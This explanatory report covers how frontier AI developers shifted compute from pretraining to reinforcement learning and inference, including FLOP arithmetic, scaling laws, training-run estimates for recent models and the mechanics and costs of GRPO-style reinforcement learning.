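# The shift of frontier AI spending from pretraining to reinforcement learning and inference

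## What developers spend computing power on

AI developers use computing power to run experiments before training, to train models, and to run the finished models for customers. For years the largest training runs drew nearly all the attention, since each generation of models came from a run many times the size of the last. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the best available capability. In late 2024 they began to put a growing share of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and training favours the attempts that score well. They also let models compute for longer on each task, and they rented or built a great deal of capacity to serve users. Meanwhile pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, grew little for a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*,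 a review of the science of general-purpose AI, finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger.

### The life of a model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each new token, the computer multiplies and adds numbers using the parameters. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. People in the field measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP.

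Before developers train a major model, they train many smaller ones to test new ideas. If an idea helps a small model, they try it on a bigger one, because a method that works at small scale can fail at large scale and the large run is too expensive to repeat. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much compute AI developers use, notes that the industry often calls these tests "derisking runs". Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who regards them as essential before a long pretraining run. Developers also spend compute on synthetic data, which is text that models write to train other models, and on complete models that they never release, as Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

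Developers next pretrain the model. They gather and filter an enormous body of text and other data, and train the model to predict each next token in it. The average error of these predictions is the pretraining loss. After each batch of text, the computer works backwards through the network to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, then shifts each one slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is more likely to continue a text than to answer a question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a pretraining run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months.

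Post-training is all the training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates complete attempts, called rollouts. A person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning takes computing power both to generate the rollouts and to update the model.

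At release, the developer builds the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, filters and web access. From then on, most of the computing work is inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Inference for customers is called serving. A developer pays for a training run once, but the cost of serving recurs with every request and grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. Reasoning models produce much longer answers because they write out a long chain of intermediate text before they reply.

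Developers use inference for their own research and development as well as for customers. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a running list of short findings, estimated that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. Generating rollouts is also inference done for research and development. Whether a chip is training or running a model is therefore a poor guide to what its owner is using it for.

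### Counting the operations

Two rules of thumb turn these activities into numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive them from the structure of the network. To process one token the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, or about 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters. Training needs this forward pass and then a backward pass, the step that traces the error to its sources, which takes about 4N more. The sum is 6N per token, and so for a run over D tokens

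training FLOP ≈ 6ND.

Generating text needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2N floating-point operations per token, where N is the number of parameters in the model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) applies this figure to both the tokens a user sends and the tokens the model generates.

N here means active parameters, those the model uses on a given token. Many recent models store far more parameters than that, because they divide part of the network into "experts" and route each token through only a few of them. Both rules leave out the work of looking back over the preceding text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their models mostly read about a thousand tokens at a time. In their formula, the omitted term grows with the length of the text, and it equals the 2N term at 120,000 tokens for a model whose internal vectors are 10,000 numbers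 wide. An agent on a long task can reach that length, at which point the rule gives only half the true figure, unless the model is designed to reduce the work of looking back, as many now are.

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, as much data as Meta used for its Llama 3 models, takes 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Each token the model processes for customers takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so serving 45 trillion tokens takes as much computation as pretraining. The same ratio holds for a model of any size, because pretraining takes 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token and serving takes 2. Serving therefore matches pretraining once the model has processed three tokens for customers for every token it trained on.

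Forty-five trillion tokens is not much for a popular service. Google's models process over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, according to PC Gamer's *'AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever'* from May 2026. At that rate, they process 45 trillion in about ten hours. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because Google spreads the traffic over many models of different sizes.

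### Why the pretraining run was the yardstick

Until 2024 people ranked models, and the companies behind them, largely by the size of the pretraining run. They had good reason to, because Kaplan and colleagues had trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss fell along smooth curves as they added parameters, data or compute. The curves were power laws, meaning that multiplying the input by a given factor always reduces the loss by the same fraction, and some held over more than seven orders of magnitude. When compute was well divided between model size and data, ten times as much of it lowered the loss by about 11 percent. A developer could therefore forecast the loss of a large run before paying for it. Loss is only a stand-in for usefulness, but apparently a good one. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models and found that loss closely tracked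 average performance on a battery of tests.

Researchers disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase on a bigger model. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, by a little over three times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters and normally shrinks during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run and judged training on less data by the losses partway through. This made it look less effective than it would have been with a schedule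 matched to the smaller amount of data.

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in a formula,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, E is the part that no model can remove because text is not fully predictable, and the other two terms are the penalties for too small a model and too little data. A, B, α and β are constants that they fitted to their runs. Adding parameters shrinks only one of the penalties, which is why a giant model on a modest amount of text wastes compute. They tested the point directly. Gopher, an existing model, had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens, and Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. The field took from this a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

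The model in the worked example has 150 training tokens per parameter, far above the 20-to-one rule, and for good reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule is optimal only in the sense that it gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. A developer that expects many users wants to minimise the compute for training and serving together, which is 6ND plus 2N for every token served, and will accept a longer training run to get a smaller model. Sardana and colleagues calculate that a developer that wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens can use 17 percent less total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data. A real weakness of this method is that the developer has to guess the demand before training starts. Still, developers were taking expected serving compute into account in pretraining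 runs well before reasoning models appeared.

Training compute remained the standard measure while training runs kept growing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of notable models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and credited scale with about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the preceding decade. OpenAI raised training compute roughly a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern, but OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5.

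### Four quantities

Claims that AI "spending" or "scale" has levelled off or exploded may refer to any of four quantities: the FLOP used in one final training run, the cost of that run, a company's yearly R&D compute, or its total chip capacity. One of these can change while another stays the same.

A final training run is the run, or series of runs, that produces a released model, excluding experiments and failed attempts. Its FLOP depend on the model and the data, and its cost also depends on the chips. To estimate the cost, Denain and Wu divide the FLOP by the speed a chip actually achieves, which is its peak speed times its utilisation (the fraction of that peak it reaches). They then multiply the resulting chip-hours by the hourly price. The worked example's 9 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 10 million chip-hours and cost about $20 million on Nvidia H800 chips running at a quarter of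 their peak speed and priced at $2 an hour. Within the ranges Denain and Wu assume for utilisation and price, the same run could cost between $11 million and $51 million.

The price of computing power also changes from year to year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, but the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in 2026. Over the longer term, costs have risen more slowly than FLOP. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, counting hardware, energy and staff.

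R&D compute is all the computing power a company uses to develop models: final training runs, experiments, data generation and its researchers' own use of models. It excludes the inference used to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and, based on projections, about $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run for its flagship model probably shrank. It also estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Dollar figures do not convert neatly into FLOP because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

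Chip capacity is the amount of hardware a company can use at a given moment. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI rented nearly all of this hardware, so counting only the chips it owned would leave out most of its capacity. In 2025 it divided the capacity about evenly between R&D and inference.

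A developer with more computing capacity can attempt a bigger training run, but may prefer to run many experiments instead. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data center could already complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. According to Transformer, a run of 10^27 FLOP in 2025 would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for customers and experiments. Capacity and spending have both grown since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The 2026 figure includes both research and serving models to users, so it doesn't show how large any single training run was.

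Two claims about the shift need to be tested against these quantities. One is that developers are racing less because pretraining runs have stopped growing, meaning that rivalry now pushes them less to spend, hurry or skimp on precautions. The other is that the race never slowed and only moved to other kinds of spending.

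## Whether pretraining runs stopped growing

Both claims depend on pretraining runs having gone flat, which is true of some runs and false of others. People may mean the largest run that any company completed or the run behind the best model available, and for much of 2025 these runs produced different models. Whether growth counts as flat also depends on how much people expected. Epoch AI estimates roughly fivefold yearly growth for the largest runs, so "flat" here means growth of less than twofold a year. The cut-off is arbitrary, but most of the estimates are far from it.

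### Estimates by model

Frontier developers rarely publish the FLOP of a training run, so nearly every figure is an outsider's estimate. The best-supported estimate is for GPT-4, which the essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* calculates in three ways. The first applies the 6ND rule to the model's reported 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, which gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The second also gives 2 × 10^25, based on other reports that OpenAI ran 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for three months at a third of their peak speed. The third multiplies GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 by OpenAI's usual hundredfold increase between generations, which gives 3 × 10^25. None of these inputs is official, and the reports may draw on the same leaks, so the agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems.

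The essay assumes that GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute of GPT-4, or somewhat over 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Estimates for xAI's Grok 4 vary more. Some people estimate 10^27 FLOP, but Transformer calls that figure dubious and notes other estimates closer to 10^26. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train and GPT-4.5 slightly less, so the two runs were probably of similar size, at a few times 10^26 FLOP.

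Epoch AI's median estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. When nothing has leaked, outsiders have to work from what customers can see. For instance, Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's size from its price and how fast it produced tokens, because a larger model costs more to run and usually answers more slowly. This method is rough because the price includes an unknown profit margin, and even with a correct parameter count, outsiders still have to guess the number of training tokens. Epoch AI is therefore much less sure of its estimates for GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 than it is that GPT-5 used less compute.

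| Model | Released | Estimated training FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | Multiple at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2 × 10^26 | 10 | 23 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 10^26 to 10^27 | 5 to 50 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 | 48 |

These figures cover the whole final run, including post-training. Post-training adds little to GPT-4's total, but GPT-5's pretraining must have been smaller than its total.

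From GPT-4 to GPT-5, OpenAI's compute per flagship model grew by about 1.5 times a year, which is flat by the definition above. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The largest runs kept growing. GPT-4.5 represents growth of about threefold a year, which is slower than before but far from flat. But the largest runs no longer produced clearly better models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, another very large run, did not clearly beat its rivals on benchmarks, and Grok 4, which xAI pretrained on more data than any earlier model, was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

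### Why the best models stopped getting bigger

Epoch AI's explanation for GPT-5 is that OpenAI could get more from an extra dollar spent on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, and that it could not yet do reinforcement learning on the scale of GPT-4.5's training run.

Until about September 2024, developers spent roughly a hundred times as much on pretraining as on post-training for most language models. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost only another $4 million. With the methods behind reasoning models, tripling post-training became at least as useful as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using these methods could even cut pretraining about tenfold, to $20 million in the example, and still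 match the original performance. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate, because Epoch AI had little data and the saving varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could have made a better model still by applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI argues that it was short of time. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and the public had been waiting for a "GPT-5" since late 2023. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of trial and error, as well as tasks and data that people must design and collect. Each trial requires the model to generate rollouts, which takes more time and compute on a larger model, so a smaller model allowed more experiments before the deadline. This explanation fits the facts well, although Epoch AI is inferring OpenAI's motives from outside.

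Many people drew the simpler lesson from GPT-4.5 that pretraining was no longer worthwhile. The model was poorly received. OpenAI's launch video showed only small improvements over GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much. Six weeks later OpenAI announced it would withdraw the model. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models and saw this as "a big disaster".

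*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* argues that the returns to pretraining never worsened. The essay uses eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months in 2024. Meta's methods had little time to improve between releases, so differences in performance should come mainly from the amount of pretraining. The essay fits a curve of benchmark performance against compute and extends it to GPT-4.5, which lands on or above it. It argues that GPT-4.5 looked disappointing because customers compared it with GPT-4o and the reasoning models, which had improved by other means, rather than with the original GPT-4.

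The argument is persuasive but not conclusive. Llama 3's largest model took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, by the 6ND rule, so the curve has to be extrapolated to roughly seven times the compute of its last point, and to a different company's model. GPT-4.5's training compute is also an estimate. A reader of the essay added that post-training had become more effective between the generations, and perhaps more focused on these benchmarks, so some of GPT-4.5's score may come from post-training. Still, the comparison shows no sign of a collapse in returns. A tenfold increase in compute improved results about as much as expected from earlier models, at a time when reinforcement learning was producing larger gains with far less compute.

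A shortage of text is a less convincing cause. xAI found enough data for Grok 4, so the supply had not run out at the scale of 2025. It could still hold back larger runs, and Epoch AI lists high-quality pretraining data among the possible constraints. If parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, a run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute needs ten times its text, or about 130 trillion tokens. It is unclear how much good text remains for the next increase in scale, and how far synthetic data can make up the difference.

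The cost of serving had already made developers favour smaller models. The essay estimates that GPT-4o and a 2024 Claude Sonnet model were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4, and they performed as well or better. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered for GPT-5, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it by training a smaller, cheaper model on its outputs. For reasoning, a larger model can even be cheaper to serve. A model with twice the parameters costs twice as much per token, but it is cheaper per task if it needs less than half as many tokens to reach the answer. The essay predicts that this will eventually bring developers back to pretraining.

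Chips set a firmer limit. You calculated for Transformer that a run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would need about 800,000 H100s for months, while OpenAI had around 500,000 processors of all kinds at the start of 2025. To repeat the hundredfold step every two years, a developer would have to increase its capacity tenfold each year, which You regards as unrealistic. Only xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, was thought to be large enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP at a single site, and spreading the work over several sites is less efficient. These limits explain why nobody took the next hundredfold step on schedule. But OpenAI had already completed the larger GPT-4.5 run, so the smaller size of GPT-5's training run is instead explained by the shortage of time and the better returns from reinforcement learning.

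OpenAI may also have tried and failed to scale up pretraining. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that it is more or less common knowledge that the company failed at this for two years. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-4.5, a larger run that OpenAI finished, unless the company's failure was in turning large runs into products worth keeping. The claim is hearsay, though OpenAI's own figures from 2026 lend it some support.

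### The forecast for GPT-6

If cheap gains from reinforcement learning caused the pause, it should have ended when those gains ran out. Epoch AI predicted this in September 2025. By one estimate, developers were increasing this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1 percent of pretraining catches up in eight months, after which further increases are expensive. Epoch AI therefore doubted this growth could last much more than a year. It expected the next flagship, GPT-6, to use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI nevertheless expected no run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

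Epoch AI said the forecast could be wrong if good pretraining data or good tasks for reinforcement learning are harder to find than assumed. It also noted that "training compute" is hard to define. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total.

GPT-6 came out in 2026, but it is still unclear whether the forecast held, because OpenAI and Google do not publish training FLOP for GPT-6 or Gemini 4. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, released earlier that year, suggests that GPT-5.5 is larger than GPT-5.4, though it gives no size. OpenAI wrote that larger models are often slower to serve, but that GPT-5.5 generates tokens as fast as GPT-5.4 and needs significantly fewer of them for the same coding tasks. The serving argument for larger models predicts this saving in tokens.

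More is known about Anthropic, which has stated that most of its 2026 Claude models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. backslashN (2026) started a discussion of the statement on LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the size of training runs, replied that under this claim the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. In his calculations, he assumes that the first Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He also guesses that Anthropic's next, larger pretraining run, which the company has postponed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

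Nesov says that these are guesses, and even an informed outsider's guesses can be far off. He had estimated that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models used 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic's statement, he concluded that several of them probably used under 10^26, which would make his first estimate at least three times too high for those models. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because he had counted operations on 8-bit numbers, which chips carry out about twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones.

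If the guess for Fable 5 is about right, Anthropic's largest run of early 2026 was at most slightly larger than GPT-4.5's a year earlier. OpenAI or Google may have done much larger runs. The strongest support for the forecast is that GPT-6 probably used more compute than GPT-5, but it is unknown whether GPT-6 also used more than GPT-4.5.

### Pretraining progress without a known run size

A developer can improve pretraining without a larger run by choosing better data or methods. The pretraining loss captures the combined effect of these improvements. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist reported several years of the company's pretraining losses to help developers agree on shared safety measures (Pachocki, 2026).

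The unit is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) computes it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text, then averaging the results. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Pachocki's figures as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A score of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 40 percent, and a score of 0.76 means 47 percent.

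METR, a research organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI models, analysed OpenAI's numbers two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). According to the paper, OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speed-up at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The steeper line covers less than a year of releases.

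The gentle slope of the trend line is also a little misleading. At 0.022 a year, the loss falls by about 0.08 between 2022 and early 2026, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone accounts for that much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, compares the individual points and finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 did much better and scored about as well as GPT-5.5. Steady improvement began only with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's pretraining therefore advanced once between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, with the large run for GPT-4.5, which it withdrew. Its flagship models then went back to weaker base models. The scores suggest that GPT-5 had a smaller pretraining run than GPT-4.5, and they are better evidence of this than any estimate from prices. They also support the essay's claim that GPT-4.5 gained from its extra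 compute.

Some of the chart's shape may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. GPT-4o and later models use a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with a larger vocabulary than GPT-4's. Larger vocabularies produce longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its chart understates the progress after GPT-4. Mowshowitz reports this concern, along with Toby Ord's suspicion that the whole shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts Ord is right, but points out that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The test set is also entirely code, so training on more code would lower the loss without necessarily improving the model at anything else.

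Raschka takes the data as proof that pretraining never plateaued, a claim that holds better for 2026 than for earlier years. He still wants the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the recent fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

gw thinks the answer is some of each, and objects that METR should have started from a mundane explanation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a pretrained model with the internal name Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is almost exactly when the loss begins to fall faster. In gw's account OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of accumulated ideas in one go, and then used computing capacity that it had built up in the meantime for a few larger runs in quick succession. If so, a good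 part of the acceleration is a backlog clearing, and it should fade.

Anthropic's figures fit this reading. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR found this curve also fell faster in 2026, though the change was less clear than in OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly level. The two companies test on different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. If the whole industry had run short of text, or pretraining had stopped yielding gains, Anthropic's loss should have levelled off too, but it kept falling. Anthropic has since trained models at the frontier with less compute than GPT-4.5 probably took. The long pause in pretraining progress therefore seems specific to OpenAI, regardless of whether other companies'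 runs kept growing.

### Loss and capability

METR found no sharp rise in ability in early 2026 of the kind a sharp fall in loss might produce, either in its own capability index or in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Reasoning models arrived around then, while OpenAI's loss was hardly changing. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to the clearest example, GPT-4o and o3. The two models had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the index, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

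The timing also differs by company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist finds that scores for OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while those for Anthropic's models did so only in late 2025. Many people credit Anthropic's change to coding agents that speed up research, but nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes and reached Anthropic later. Neither date matches the break in OpenAI's loss.

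Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. According to Techkoll's summary, models differ both in the quality of their pretraining and in how well they use additional output tokens to improve their answers. Both indexes let models write at length, so improving either raises the score. OpenAI could have improved mainly its models' use of tokens in 2024 and 2025 and mainly its base models in 2026, and the score would have climbed steadily throughout. The hypothesis is sensible, but the researchers devised it to explain a discrepancy they already knew about, and nobody has yet tested it on new models.

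Open-weight models allow a more direct check, because anyone can download their parameters and measure the base model's loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models whose base models had equal loss. Their capability scores still rose over time, at 52 percent of the speed of the best open-weight models overall (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). So roughly half the progress came without any improvement in loss, and the rest coincided with better pretraining. Ivanov is not sure that the result carries over to closed models such as OpenAI's.

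The new base models may only now be showing a stronger effect on capability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as higher than the trend for reasoning models before Astra would have predicted. But this is a single model from a different developer, and its score could be due to reinforcement learning as easily as to pretraining.

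## Reinforcement learning as a use of computing power

OpenAI preferred reinforcement learning (RL) to a bigger pretraining run. The amount of computing power RL uses depends mainly on the number of tasks, the number of attempts the model makes at each task and the length of those attempts.

### From attempts to an update

Developers usually fine-tune the pretrained model on some worked solutions first. During RL, the model writes several attempts at the same problem, such as a competition math question. The attempts differ because the software picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. A program compares each final answer with the known one and assigns a reward, say 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The software then updates the parameters and moves on to other problems. A long run repeats this cycle several thousand times.

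A reward of 1 means little by itself, since nearly every attempt at an easy problem earns it. The software needs to know whether an attempt did better than this model usually does on this problem. Older methods trained a second network to predict the usual score. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used for its reasoning model R1, drops the second network and takes the average of the group of attempts instead. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the formula for the "advantage" of attempt i:

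advantage_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε),

where r_i is the attempt's reward, mean(r) is the average reward in the group, std(r) is the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the rewards vary), and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

If the model makes 16 attempts and gets 4 right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43, or about −0.6. If only one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is +3.9, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, although the developer paid for all 16 attempts.

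To update the model, the software takes each token in an attempt and divides the probability the model now gives it by the probability it had when the model wrote the attempt, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Training adjusts the parameters to increase the result. In the version of DeepSeek's recipe that Khatri and colleagues ran, raising the probability of a token in a good attempt no longer increases the result once the ratio passes 1.2. For a token that started at 40 percent, that limit is 48 percent. The limit keeps a few lucky attempts from changing the model drastically.

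Developers have since altered the formula. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, trains its own coding models, called Composer. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why the company no longer divides by the standard deviation. When every attempt in a group is equally correct, the rewards differ only because of minor differences in behaviour, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns these into large advantages. Cursor also removed a term that divides each attempt's contribution by its length, because that term gives a long wrong answer a weaker correction per token than a short one.

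GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, however good or bad the individual step was. This is tolerable for a page of mathematics but less so for a coding agent, whose rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. One bad command among hundreds hardly affects the final reward. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more local correction that Cursor added for that model. Where the model has made a mistake, the software inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for that step. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint.

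### The arithmetic of a run

By the rules of thumb for pretraining and inference, RL takes about 2N FLOP to generate a token and 6N more to train on it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) derive this estimate of 8N FLOP per rollout token for GRPO in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. The total rises to 10N if the developer also runs each attempt through a fixed copy of the original model, which some do to keep the new model from drifting too far from it.

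The model in the earlier worked example has 100 billion active parameters and takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. If it makes 16 attempts at each of a million problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, it generates 1.6 × 10^11 tokens. At 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, the reinforcement learning run takes about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.4 percent of pretraining.

Because RL starts from such a low base, the first tenfold increase in RL compute raises the model's total training compute by only 13 percent. The second takes RL to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than pretraining, and more than doubles the total. A third tenfold increase would multiply the total by six.

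These steps show why Epoch AI expected RL's rapid growth to be brief. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* points out that once RL uses as much compute as the largest training runs, it can grow no faster than they do, about fourfold a year. The limit applies to compute, however, and Epoch AI notes that models could keep improving quickly through better data and methods.

### Why chips work less efficiently in RL

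RL costs more per FLOP than pretraining, because chips perform fewer FLOP per hour. In pretraining the whole text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. In a rollout each token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to generate them in sequence. The chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory for every new token, which leaves its arithmetic units idle much of the time. Rollouts generated in parallel can share each fetch, but each one needs its own memory for the text so far.

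Attempts also finish at different times. One coding agent may install a package and run many commands while another finishes almost immediately, according to AI Engineer's account of Cursor's training. If the software waits for the slowest attempt before updating the model, chips that have finished their attempts sit idle.

Most large developers therefore separate the two jobs, so that some chips generate attempts continuously while others train on whatever has arrived. In the system Khatri and colleagues prefer, the training chips send new parameters to the generating chips as soon as an update is ready, and the model continues its unfinished attempts with the new parameters. This wastes less time, but the model trains partly on attempts by an older version of itself, and too large a gap between versions makes training unstable. Khatri and colleagues let the training chips get at most eight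 updates ahead of the generating chips.

Their set-up gives a rough measure of the inefficiency. Of the 80 chips in a typical run, 64 generated attempts and 16 trained the model. Generation is a quarter of the arithmetic under the 8N rule, but it used four-fifths of the chips. If both groups were fully occupied, each training chip performed about 12 times as many useful operations as each generating chip.

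In the worked example, pretraining cost $20 million. The RL run would cost about $280,000, or 1.4 percent of that, at the same utilisation. If four chips generate attempts for every one that trains, the run would cost about $1.1 million, or 5 percent. RL would then overtake pretraining in cost after a 19-fold increase, long before it did so in FLOP. The four-to-one ratio comes from one research group's work with a small model, and developers can improve on it. Nvidia, for instance, has used 8-bit numbers for generation and 16-bit numbers for the updates.

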